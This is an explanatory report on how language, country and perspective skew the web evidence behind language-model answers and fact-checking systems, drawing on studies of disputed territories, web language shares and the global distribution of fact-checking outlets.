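# Cultural and geographic bias in English-language web evidence and its effect on language model outputs

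## How web evidence becomes part of a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to produce text. Its stored knowledge, which it absorbed in training, ends at some date and is thin on many subjects, so developers now connect models to search tools. The system searches the web, and the model uses some of the pages it finds to write an answer. Researchers have built similar systems that check public claims and give a verdict. The pages that an answer or verdict is based on are its evidence.

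Web evidence comes unevenly from the world's countries and languages. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites research that places more than 78% of web domains in the United States and Europe. It also cites figures from 48 countries in which the share of people who get news from AI chatbots rose from 7% to 10% within a year. If those chatbots rely heavily on English pages, or on publishers in a handful of countries, users will often see some accounts of an event and hardly ever see others. The size of this imbalance depends on the steps between the web page and the answer.

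### One question, from the web to the answer

The governments of China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei each claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Vietnamese and Chinese sources tend to give different answers about who owns them, and a foreign encyclopedia may list the claims without choosing one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which country the islands belong to, in English and in the claimants' languages. Their dataset, BordIRlines, contains 720 such multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories.

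When first asked without any documents, GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "People's Republic of China" in Chinese. Its answer depended on the language of the question even before any search.

The researchers then gave the model text from Wikipedia, which they used as a stand-in for the web. Wikipedia's language editions have separate editors and often separate sources. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia and Hungary fought in 1330, and found that only 2 of 119 citations appeared in more than one edition.

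A search tool does not look through the web itself. It looks through an index, a stored collection of pages, and a page outside the index cannot reach the answer. Li and colleagues indexed only the Wikipedia articles on each territory and its claimants, cut into paragraphs. Their retriever, the part of the system that finds and ranks documents, turned the question and every paragraph into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then scored each paragraph *d* against the question *q* by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

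score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score approaches 1 as the lists point in the same direction. With multilingual embeddings, a Vietnamese question can match an English paragraph. The formula has no term for who wrote a paragraph, where they wrote it, or whether it is true.

The generator, the language model that writes the answer, received the ten highest-scoring paragraphs, the question, and an instruction to consider both the documents and its prior knowledge. When all ten paragraphs were in English, the answers to the Chinese questions changed from China to Vietnam, although most of the paragraphs were neutral. When Li and colleagues also asked for an explanation with citations, the answers again differed by query language, even though the retriever had found the same neutral English paragraph for every language. When asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o explained that Vietnam's claims were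 well established, but when asked in simplified Chinese, it cited China's administration of the area from Hainan. This is a single dispute in an artificial format, but the answer changed at two stages, retrieval and generation, and a reader who saw only the answers could not have told which stage was responsible.

### Retrieval-augmented generation and automated fact-checking

This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) test its two phases, retrieval and generation, separately because poor retrieval would otherwise distort any judgement of the generator. Developers like RAG because it lets a model answer questions about ongoing events and ties its statements to documents that readers can inspect.

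In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company. These commercial assistants first decide whether to search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so one product may answer a question from web pages while another answers it from the model's stored knowledge. If the assistant searches, it rewrites the user's message as one or more short queries, usually of fewer than 15 words, and often refines them after seeing the first results. The platform's search tool returns about 5 to 14 links per query, and the model writes its answer from these.

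The links under an answer don't reliably show where its content came from. Amani and colleagues studied answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and traced between 14% and 53% of the claims to pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Another 15% to 20% or more matched no retrieved page and probably came from stored knowledge. Automated judges matched the claims to pages, mostly in English conversations, and human annotators agreed with them 93% of the time.

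Stored knowledge also has national biases. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages, again without supplying documents. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of the answers to questions in Russian and in about half of the answers in other languages. Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly all answers, whatever the language.

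Automated fact-checking is a narrower task, in which a system receives a claim, such as a sentence from a politician's speech, and decides whether the evidence supports it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) divides the task into choosing which claims to check, retrieving evidence, and predicting whether the claim is true, with a written justification as an optional fourth step. Researchers train and test these systems on claims that people have already checked. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) assembled 4,568 such claims in *AVERITEC*. Paid annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from the web. For instance, to test whether Japan's fastest train reaches 400 km/h, an annotator would ask which train is the fastest and then look up its top speed.

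The annotator finally chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last also covers statements that are true but misleading. A chatbot can explain its uncertainty over several paragraphs, but a fact-checking system has to reduce the same evidence to one label, so a gap in the evidence can change the verdict.

### Language, country, culture and perspective

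People often use "English sources" to mean American and British ones. This is misleading because a page's language, its publisher's country, its author's cultural background, and the perspective of its text often but not always align. Perspective here means a position or framing that some identifiable group holds.

An audit of web sources can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it counts languages or countries. For example, a Nairobi newspaper's English report on a Kenyan election would pass a filter that keeps only English pages, and it is a domestic source for Kenyan readers. A Madrid newspaper's Spanish report on a protest in Peru is in the language most Peruvians speak, and a Spanish search from Lima may well return it, but its publisher is foreign. An audit by language would class the Nairobi report as part of English dominance and the Madrid report as local, while an audit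 by country would class the Nairobi report as local and the Madrid report as foreign. Neither audit would show whether the Madrid paper's correspondent grew up in Peru or whether the Nairobi paper supports the government.

Some of the four properties are easier to measure than others. Software can identify a page's language fairly reliably. To determine its country, Kerche and colleagues look first at the ending of the web address (.pe for Peru), then at the site's registration record, and then at where most of its visitors live, and they manually check the 500 most frequent news sites. This procedure locates the publisher but not the author. The researchers also vary the user's location separately from the query language, since a Peruvian in Miami who asks in Spanish and a tourist in Lima who asks in English may receive different pages.

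Perspective is the hardest of the four to measure, because somebody has to read the text. Li and colleagues had students and GPT-4o label the same Wikipedia paragraphs. Their labels matched fairly well on relevance to the dispute but poorly on which claimant a paragraph favoured.

An article's language does not always indicate which nation's view it favors, as the Posada articles show. Creanga and colleagues classed 91% of citations in the Romanian edition as supporting the Romanian account of the battle. In the Hungarian edition, they classed 25% as supporting the Hungarian account and 23% as supporting the Romanian one.

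### Three ways evidence can be skewed

A set of evidence is skewed when it represents some perspectives much more fully than others relevant to the same question. Coverage, selection or judgement can cause this.

Coverage skew means that pages are missing, whether because nobody wrote them, nobody put them online, or the index leaves them out. An index built from the sources of the English article on Posada would lack almost everything that Romanian and Hungarian editors cite.

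Selection skew occurs when pages are in the index but the system does not select them. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a coverage problem, in which the pages are missing from the index. For example, Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube supplied more results than most other sites in ChatGPT and Grok but none in Claude. Claude's search tool may lack those pages or rank them too low to appear, and the two problems would need different remedies.

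Judgement skew arises when a person or a model weighs the pages by one group's standards. For example, the last annotators to review each AVeriTeC claim could use only the background knowledge of an "average English speaker". This rule keeps verdicts from resting on private expertise, but it also means that a fact everyone in Lagos knows counts as unknown unless someone has documented it. The models that generate answers also make such judgements, as the two readings of the Spratly paragraph suggest.

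An English-only rule can produce any of these skews, depending on where it sits.

One setting in BordIRlines restricts retrieval to English Wikipedia. Li and colleagues measured geopolitical bias by comparing how often a model names the country in control of a territory when asked in that country's language and when asked in the other claimants' languages. With only English documents, GPT-4o's rates were 82.6% and 74.5%, a relative gap of 10.9%. With documents in all the relevant languages, the gap fell to 2.4%. Yet answers in different languages agreed more often with English-only retrieval (90.1%) than with retrieval in all the relevant languages (85.2%). The answers that still differed presumably followed national lines more closely, so agreement across languages is weak evidence of balance.

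Some systems translate every question into English before searching, a practice known as English pivoting. Search agents, which plan their own searches, can choose a language for each query. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions whose key clues have no usable English or Chinese name. One question leads to a town through a church with a name only in French and a person with a name only in Serbian. The best model averaged 69.7%. Staying in the language of the prompt or switching back to English accounted for only 5.8% of the errors. Far more often, the agents switched to the wrong language or used only some of the languages they needed. The questions were designed to be impossible to answer by searching only in English, which may push agents to switch languages sooner than an everyday question would, so the 5.8% figure is not good evidence that agents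 rarely make this error in ordinary searches.

The AVeriTeC dataset takes its claims only from English-language fact-checking articles. It therefore leaves out any claim that only Portuguese-language outlets have checked, even if the claim is important in Brazil.

The AVeriTeC guidelines for annotators discuss a claim that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. An annotator who finds no such announcement would normally count that against the claim, but the relevant official channels do not publish in English, so the announcement might exist without a translation. The guidelines therefore direct the annotator to choose "not enough evidence". This instruction is reasonable, but it means that models later learn from a label that reflects the limits of English-language evidence.

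### Skew and error

A set of evidence or an answer can be skewed even if every statement in it is correct, and it can be balanced but still contain errors. Skew and error therefore need separate tests.

Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, is an example of one-sided evidence without an obvious error. Most of the opinionated documents that Li and colleagues retrieved favoured Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, tended to answer "Russia" without documents but answered "Ukraine" with them, which is the position of much of the international community. Adding pro-Russian pages would have made the evidence more balanced, but it would not have made the answer more correct by that standard. Evidence can also be one-sided because of what it omits. An account of early radio that mentions only Marconi may get every date and patent right but still leave out Alexander Popov, whom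 many Russians regard as the inventor of radio.

Balanced evidence can also contain falsehoods. Creanga and colleagues imagine two sources that report 15,000 and 1,500 casualties for the same battle. If a system retrieves both, its evidence is balanced but at least one number is wrong, and if it averages them, it produces a figure that neither source supports. Creanga and colleagues distinguish such factual contradictions from disputes of interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, which further documents may not settle. Sharma and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiments, using invented documents about a festival that contradict each other on facts and others about a war that each take one side.

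Skew is harder to measure than error because it is harder to agree on what an unskewed set of results would look like. For Latin American news, Kerche and colleagues say that results should ideally be neither purely local nor purely international, which leaves the right proportion open. Creanga and colleagues call a summary neutral if it attributes each claim to the tradition behind it and endorses none. They applied this standard to Romanian and Turkish accounts of a night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When a model was given claims from both sides and simply asked to summarise them, it often adopted one side's version and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. With the same evidence, an explicit instruction to preserve the disagreement raised the score to 1.00. However, the test covered only one event, and another language model did the scoring.

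## What an English-only restriction leaves out

An English-only restriction excludes about half of the web's sites or about four-fifths of its pages, depending on which count is used. It also changes which countries the remaining pages come from and whose accounts from those countries a model can find.

### How much of the web is in English

About 1.5 billion people speak English, a little under a fifth of the world's population. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 372 million first-language speakers and 1,121 million additional-language speakers in its 2026 figures, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *List of languages by total number of speakers*. Such totals are rough because some countries have no recent census and some counts are inflated for political reasons.

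The best-known figure for English on the web comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies websites use. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026 and no other language above 6%. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), which has measured languages online since the late 1990s, prefers to count pages. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts English at only 20.1%. The table gives both counts beside speaker totals from Wanyoike's *The most spoken languages worldwide* (2026), which drew them from the data company Statista.

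| Language | Speakers in 2025 (millions) | Share of websites (W3Techs' count) | Share of pages, whole web (OBDILCI's count) | Share of pages, million most visited sites (OBDILCI's count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,520 | 49.5% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,180 | 1.3% | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Hindi | 609 | under 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Spanish | 559 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
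| French | 312 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Bengali | 284 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Portuguese | 267 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

Much of the gap comes from multilingual sites. OBDILCI's *English@Web* argues that W3Techs assigns each site a single language based on its home page, and that home pages often contain some English even when the rest of the site does not. OBDILCI finds that 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. A hotel chain's site that opens in English and has versions in six other languages would count as English in a tally of sites, even though only about a seventh of its pages are in English.

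The million most visited websites average about three language versions each, including sites with only one. If 21.8% of those versions are in English, roughly 65% of the sites have an English version. An English-only filter would then keep some part of most popular sites but drop most of their text, and the part it keeps may be only a summary.

OBDILCI's figure for the whole web is less certain. Nobody can crawl tens of billions of pages and identify the language of each, so Pimienta, Blanco and de Oliveira (2023) estimate the shares indirectly in *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*. They collect figures about countries, such as how many people subscribe to a social network, and convert them into figures about languages using the number of speakers in each country. The results therefore partly reflect how many speakers each language has. The researchers set the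 margin of error at 20% either way by their own judgement, and they say no statistical calculation supports it.

OBDILCI replies that W3Techs' numbers are implausible. By its observations, a language's share of web content is rarely less than half or more than double its share of internet users, but W3Techs' figures imply a ratio of 0.08 for Chinese and 0.02 for Hindi. The argument is weaker than it looks for Hindi, because many Indians who speak Hindi publish in English. It is also inconclusive for Chinese, because much Chinese text is inside apps that web crawlers cannot read.

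For a system that searches the web, popular sites probably matter more than the web as a whole. Pimienta and colleagues cite an estimate that search engines index less than 10% of some 50 billion pages. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) finds English on 59.8% of the 1,000 most popular sites and 47.8% of the top million. Search results may therefore lean towards English even without a language restriction. The 50% figure often appears without these qualifications. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, for example, gives English "nearly half of global URLs". URLs are page addresses, but the number matches the count of sites.

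### Where websites and Wikipedia's editors are

Domain names are a rough guide to where websites come from. *The Global Domain Name Market in 2024* (2025), by Afnic, the organisation that runs France's .fr addresses, places 36% of the world's domain names in North America, 35% in Europe, 22% in Asia-Pacific, 5% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1% in Africa. For .com and other general endings, Afnic relies on an estimate of where the holders live. Large American registrars such as GoDaddy list a North American address in place of the customer's, so some African and Asian sites count as North American. For this reason, Afnic treats its regional shares as rough figures. Counting domains also gives an empty site the same weight as a national newspaper.

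The 78% figure that Kerche and colleagues cite for the United States and Europe probably comes from older data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geography of Top-Level Domain Names* found 78% of domains in Europe and North America in 2013, while Afnic's shares for those regions total 71%. The market has since grown by another 6.2%, according to Afnic's *Forte croissance du marché mondial des noms de domaine en 2025* (2026), though regional patterns change slowly. The Oxford data also show how unevenly people publish, with about two internet users per domain in the Netherlands and more than 50 in most of the Middle East and Africa.

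Page counts show a similar pattern. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies large parts of the web, and developers use its collections to train models. In its figures for 2026, European national domain endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6% (Common Crawl, 2026). Another 45% of pages are on .com or .net domains and could come from anywhere. Afnic estimates that two-thirds of African domains have a national ending. If the remaining African sites have about as many pages each, Africa's true share would be near 0.9%.

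Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always been skewed towards English. Part of the reason may be that it has at times set its crawler to request English content, and a multilingual site that honours the request returns its English version. A collection can therefore favour English even if it has no rule about language.

According to Wikipedia's published site statistics, the English edition has 44% of all editors (276,077 of 627,969) but only 11% of the articles. Article counts are misleading, however, because bots wrote most of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a Philippine language. Editor counts don't show where editors live, since someone in Lagos or Berlin may well edit in English. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, describes the English edition's writers as predominantly men from North America and Western Europe, but this description comes from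 a pro-reform essay with no breakdown by country.

The same essay reports 160,000 Hindi articles for 600 million speakers, or one for every 3,750 speakers, while English has one for about every 210. A Hindi-only system would have far less material than an English-only one, even for many questions about India, so for poorly covered languages the practical choice is between English alone and a mixture of languages.

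### What drops out

Official records are the clearest loss. Brazil publishes its federal decrees in Portuguese, so an English-only system checking whether the government repealed a tax must rely on somebody's English paraphrase. If nobody wrote one, the system cannot confirm the repeal, as with the Indian internet shutdown in AVeriTeC's guidelines. Local reporting is also lost. Foreign editors have little reason to translate a story about a hospital strike in a Moroccan province, and the people who could contradict a false claim about it have written in Arabic or French.

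When an event is disputed, an English-only restriction removes one party's own account and keeps only other people's descriptions of that account. British accounts call the 1982 Argentine landing on the Falkland Islands an invasion, while Argentine accounts commonly call it the recovery of the Malvinas. English pages report the Argentine claim, but usually in the words of outsiders, who choose which of its historical and legal grounds to mention. Wikipedia's language editions can differ just as much, as the Romanian and Hungarian articles on the Battle of Posada did.

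However, searching in English does not always produce a narrower set of sources. Kerche and colleagues took 1,901 events from GDELT, a database that groups the world's news reports by event. The events were in nine Latin American countries and dated from late April to late May 2025. For each event, a language model wrote a question in English and translated it into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti, or Spanish for the other countries. The researchers searched for both versions on Google, Bing and Yahoo, from the country concerned and from the United States.

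To compare the results, they calculated an effective number of news outlets. Suppose that one picks two result lists at random, *i* and *j*, and then one outlet at random from each. The chance that the two outlets are the same, averaged over all pairs of lists, is

C = average of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| |Sⱼ|)

where Sᵢ is the set of outlets in list *i*. The effective number is N = 1/C. If N is 100, the lists overlap as much as if a search engine had drawn them evenly from 100 outlets.

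Within a single country's news, people who searched locally in the local language received on average 42 fewer effective outlets than those who searched in English from the United States. On Google, the gap was 55.6. For all nine countries combined, Google's effective number of outlets was 76.5 for local users and 124 for foreign users, while Bing's and Yahoo's results varied much less. The two groups differ in location as well as language, but English searches from inside the countries also returned a wider range of outlets than local-language searches.

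This is evidence against the idea that English always narrows the range of sources. It is weaker evidence about perspectives, because Kerche and colleagues compared outlets, not the content of their articles, and fifty foreign sites can all carry the same news agency story. They also excluded events with fewer than five mentions in GDELT, which foreign outlets are least likely to have covered and about which an English-only rule probably loses the most information.

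### Who stays in, and whose views they carry

Spanish, Arabic, French and Portuguese together have about 1.47 billion speakers, nearly as many as English, though this total double-counts anyone who speaks two of the four. These languages account for 15% of websites in W3Techs' count and 18% of pages in OBDILCI's, all of which an English-only rule discards. Latin America and the Arabic-speaking world are then represented only by what they publish in English and what others write about them in English. Francophone Africa had little on the web to begin with, and the rule removes nearly all of it.

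India, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa fare much better. Their higher courts work in English, and their governments and many of their leading newspapers publish in it. A fact-checking system restricted to English can use a Kenyan judgment in the original, but not a comparable one from Senegal, which would be in French. The restriction therefore favours some poorer countries over others, largely according to which empire once governed them.

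Even in these countries, English pages represent some people better than others. Most Indians do not speak English, and those who do are more often urban and well educated. An English newspaper in Delhi serves these readers and may cover a dispute over farm prices or caste quotas differently from a Hindi paper in a small town. The same problem occurs with other languages. Kerche and colleagues used French for their local searches in Haiti, where French is an official language but most people speak Haitian Creole.

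In countries where few people speak English, English-language outlets usually serve readers abroad or foreign residents. *China Daily* belongs to the Communist Party of China and presents the country to foreign readers. Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, whose English channel covers the Arab world for a global audience. The *Buenos Aires Herald* began as a paper for the city's British community. During the dictatorship of the 1970s, it reported on people the military had abducted, while most Spanish-language papers kept silent. An English-language outlet may therefore be closer to the government than the local press is, or much more independent, so researchers have to judge each outlet separately.

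### The case for English-only sources

The best argument for the restriction is that people can check the evidence. If a dataset's annotators and reviewers share only English, they have to trust whoever reads a Turkish source for them. Measuring agreement between annotators requires two people to label the same item, so each added language requires at least two competent readers. For a small research team, a well-checked English dataset may be more useful than a multilingual one that nobody can audit.

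But this argument supports using any language that the reviewers can read. A team in Nairobi could review Swahili as easily as English, and a team in Montreal could review French. The argument is also much weaker for a chatbot, whose users may read the local language better than English. A Peruvian who asks about a Peruvian law, for example, does not benefit from having the sources limited to English so that an annotator in London can check them.

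Supporters of the restriction can also point to errors in machine translation. A system may drop a negation or turn an accusation into a finding of guilt, and a reviewer who sees only the English text won't notice. English-only sourcing keeps these errors out of the pipeline, but it still relies on translation. When an English-language newspaper quotes a Chilean minister, a reporter or an agency has already translated the quote, often without printing the original. A reviewer can at least compare a machine translation with its source.

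In XRAG, an experiment cited by Kerche and colleagues, models answered questions using recent news documents in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The models scored 57.6% with the documents in their original languages and 61.6% with the documents translated into English, so translation helped on balance despite any errors it introduced. But all five are major languages, and the experiment measured correct answers to specific questions. It doesn't show how well translation would work for Hausa or Quechua, or whether the translated articles kept their slant.

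The third defence is that news agencies already cover most of the world in English. Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse all publish in English, so an English search will usually find the result of a Chilean election or the death toll of a Moroccan earthquake. Kerche and colleagues also note that international media sometimes contradict the mainstream local press, which is valuable where local outlets all take the same position. But the agencies choose stories for clients in many countries, who want the election result more than the hospital strike. Their dispatches also reappear on many sites, and a system that finds one report on ten English sites may treat it as ten confirmations, even though a single local article would have added more than the repeated copies.

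An English-only restriction is easiest to defend for internationally reported facts and for countries that keep their records in English, and hardest for claims about local affairs in other countries.

### When translating the sources is enough

Translation answers most of the objection if the system searches in the relevant language first and then translates what it finds. English pivoting translates the query into English before searching, so it may never reach the local page. For a budget figure, a vote count or the text of a decree, a competent translation gives an English-speaking reviewer nearly everything a local reader would have. The reviewer should keep the original with the translation so that a speaker of the language can check any doubtful phrase.

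Translation needs more care when the wording itself is disputed. A translator who turns "la recuperación de las Malvinas" into "the invasion of the Falklands" identifies the right event but removes the Argentine position. A literal translation with a note on both names preserves it. The reviewer also needs to know something about the publisher, because a translated article from an unfamiliar newspaper may not reveal that a minister's family owns the paper.

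Translation also requires a written text. Much of the news in northern Nigeria reaches people through Hausa-language radio, and unless someone transcribes the broadcasts and puts the transcripts online, even a search in Hausa will miss them.

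## Where fact-checking outlets are and which claims they check

Fact-checking outlets publish verdicts on public claims and explain their reasons. Their articles reach language models through search tools, which return them as evidence, and through datasets such as AVeriTeC, which researchers build from the claims in those articles. If nobody checks claims in a country, that country will rarely appear in either the evidence or the datasets.

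### The 2026 census

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University in the United States, has tracked the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. That is down from a peak of 464 in 2024, but still more than twice the number at the end of 2016. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 closed.

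The Duke Reporters' Lab counts only projects that regularly publish reports verifying statements by public figures, debunking rumours or tracking political promises. According to *How We Identify Fact-Checkers* (Adair and Stencel, 2016), the lab also considers whether a project examines all political parties, reaches conclusions about specific claims, explains its sources and methods, and discloses its funding. The lab counts each major satellite of an international organisation separately. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) had about 50 fact-checking sites in 2023, when the world total was 417 (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2023). The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies outlets against a code of principles, generally counts only the parent organisation and has about 180 members.

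The counts in the table come from the 2026 census, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), and *With half the planet going to the polls in 2024, fact-checking sputters* (Stencel and Ryan, 2024). The population figures are rounded United Nations estimates for 2024. Although the counts come from different years, they add up to between 461 and 469, close to the lab's total for 2024.

| Continent | Projects | Date of count | Population (millions) | Projects per 100 million people |
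|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 139 | 2024 | 745 | 19 |
| North America | 90 | 2023 | 610 | 15 |
| South America | 38–39 | 2022–2024 | 435 | 9 |
| Australia and Oceania | 4 | 2025 | 46 | 9 |
| Africa | 66–67 | 2022–2024 | 1,515 | 4 |
| Asia | 124–130 | 2021–2023 | 4,800 | 3 |

Europe has about seven times as many fact-checking projects per person as Asia. The United States, with 61 projects, has one for every 5.6 million people, while India, with about two dozen, has one for every 60 million. At least 77 UN members have none. In 2023 these included Russia, Vietnam and Eritrea.

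Projects also vary greatly in size. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected the English-language output of 39 certified outlets, which ranged from 96 to 20,977 fact-checks per outlet. A country with many outlets can still have regions without one. During the 2022 US elections, 25 states had no local or statewide outlet that consistently checked political statements, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*. State and local fact-checkers examined one or more statements from only 19 of the 50 governors.

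In the lab's 2021 census, which the American journalism institute Poynter published, 146 of 341 projects used English, 53 Spanish, 33 French, 14 Arabic and 12 Portuguese. Based on current speaker totals, English had about 10 projects per 100 million speakers, roughly the same as Spanish and French and more than twice as many as Arabic and Portuguese. English is not unusually well served by this measure, but three-quarters of its speakers learned it as an additional language, and many of them live in countries that few English-language projects cover. The United States alone had 61 projects in 2021, 35 of which focused on state and local politics.

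The share of certified outlets that counts as English depends on the definition. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) found that 59 of 185 IFCN members write mainly in English, while *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that 86 of 181 use English at all. An English-only dataset can therefore include outlets that publish mainly in Turkish or Hindi, but only their English work. Another 24 languages have just one certified outlet each.

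### How a claim gets a verdict

Fact-checkers take six steps to produce a verdict that software can find: they monitor for claims, choose which ones to check, research them, reach a verdict, publish it and tag it. Location and language affect all six steps.

Fact-checkers begin by monitoring what people are saying. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that answered, 78.1% named Meta's platforms (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads) as a common source of the false content they dealt with, 59.9% named X and 13.9% named Telegram. These figures partly reflect where fact-checkers look, since Meta pays many of them to check its platforms and uses software to flag suspicious posts.

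Claims that spread privately or by word of mouth are harder to monitor. In Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, news travels mainly through WhatsApp groups and markets, according to D+C's *Six key takeaways from the Africa Facts Summit 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot search private WhatsApp groups, and spoken rumours leave no online record. Some outlets ask the public for help, including one in Kenya that accepts viral photos and memes. Software can also help, but it works in few languages. The British charity Full Fact (2024) reports that 45 organisations in 26 countries used its AI tools that year, in only three languages.

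Outlets then choose which claims to check. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, treats this as news judgement, similar to an editor's choice of stories. Quelle and colleagues point out that outlets tend to choose prominent claims that have already gone viral. A false story that circulates in one district, or in a small language community, may never spread widely enough to be chosen.

Fear can also limit which claims fact-checkers choose. *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (allAfrica, 2026) describes interviews with 19 fact-checkers in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Cameroonians mostly avoided politics because they considered it dangerous to check the government. They checked claims about fires, road accidents and footballers instead. The Kenyans saw holding leaders to account as part of their job, although they also reported intimidation. Four or five interviews per country are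 too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they do show why counting a country's outlets is not enough to tell which claims get checked. A model that searches for false statements by a Cameroonian minister may find none because nobody dared to check them.

Fact-checkers also publish few verdicts on claims that turn out to be true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures showing that true or mostly true verdicts make up 11% of articles at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, two American outlets. Wack and Warren also collected posts that users of X had asked its AI assistant, Grok, to verify. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Its verdicts can be wrong, but in a sample of 600 queries, a second AI system agreed with about four-fifths of the verdicts it could assess. People evidently doubt many true claims that fact-checkers seldom write about.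 A system that relies on fact-checks will therefore find less evidence for a true but doubted claim than against a false one.

Fact-checkers' choice of topics also changes with their resources. The share of organisations in the IFCN survey that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025. Fact-checkers now give less attention to disputes over national history, such as who invented radio.

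PolitiFact advises fact-checkers to start researching a claim with evidence from the person who made it, then look for earlier fact-checks, which can point to sources and experts. Its guide says that few topics have never been fact-checked, which may be true of American politics but probably not of politics in Laos. Relying on earlier fact-checks can also lead checkers to consult experts from another country. A checker in Dhaka who finds an American article about a vaccine may call the same American epidemiologist. This does little harm if the question is medical, but a dispute over Bangladeshi land law needs an expert in that law. Local experts and witnesses may also refuse to talk. In Cameroon, officials rarely cooperate with fact-checkers, and eyewitnesses are often too frightened to speak.

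The fact-checker then decides on a verdict. Several fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to explain how they decide, and some described it as instinct. A Polish fact-checker said that agreement with a colleague reduces the risk of bias. A colleague can catch one person's mistakes but is less likely to catch an assumption that everyone in the newsroom shares.

Many outlets use labels such as "half-true", while others, such as Pagella Politica in Italy, write a verdict of a sentence or more. Dataset makers usually convert both into a small set of labels. Altuncu and colleagues could do this directly for 72,309 of their 118,112 fact-checks. They trained a language model to label the rest, and it was right 85% of the time in a test.

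In 2025, 60.6% of the organisations surveyed published in more than one language at least occasionally, up from 52.5% the year before. The rest published in only one, so a search in any other language may miss their work.

In the last step, an outlet tags its fact-check with ClaimReview, a format that software can read. The tags record the claim, who made it, when and where it appeared, who checked it, and the verdict. The Duke Reporters' Lab developed ClaimReview with Google, its sister company Jigsaw, and Schema.org, which maintains common formats for web data. Researchers can download the tags for free. Ryan reported that by June 2024 the collection covered more than 240,000 claims and that some researchers planned to use it to test language models.

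ClaimReview is an important source of fact-checks, but it does not include everything that outlets publish. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) examines 214,646 tagged claims from 2019 to 2024. English accounts for 31.6% of them, Arabic for 13.7%, Spanish for 10.6% and Hindi for 7.5%. French accounts for less than 2.7%, although more than twice as many fact-checking projects used French as Arabic in 2021. French-language outlets may tag less of their work, or a few Arabic outlets may publish a great deal.

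Quelle and colleagues found a similar gap when they took 54,150 fact-checks from Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool that uses these tags. Many certified outlets were missing, so the researchers collected 262,439 fact-checks from the outlets' own websites. This approach can also miss outlets, as Altuncu and colleagues found when technical barriers and a paywall kept them from collecting fact-checks from Reuters, *The Washington Post* and Deutsche Welle.

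### Who pays for fact-checking

Most outlets are small and depend on outside money. In the IFCN survey, 74.5% had budgets below $500,000 in 2025. Grants provided 46.2% of revenue on average, and Meta's fact-checking programme provided 34.3%, down from 45.5% in 2024. The averages for all income sources add up to about 128%, perhaps because some of them exclude organisations that received nothing from that source, so they are useful mainly for ranking the sources.

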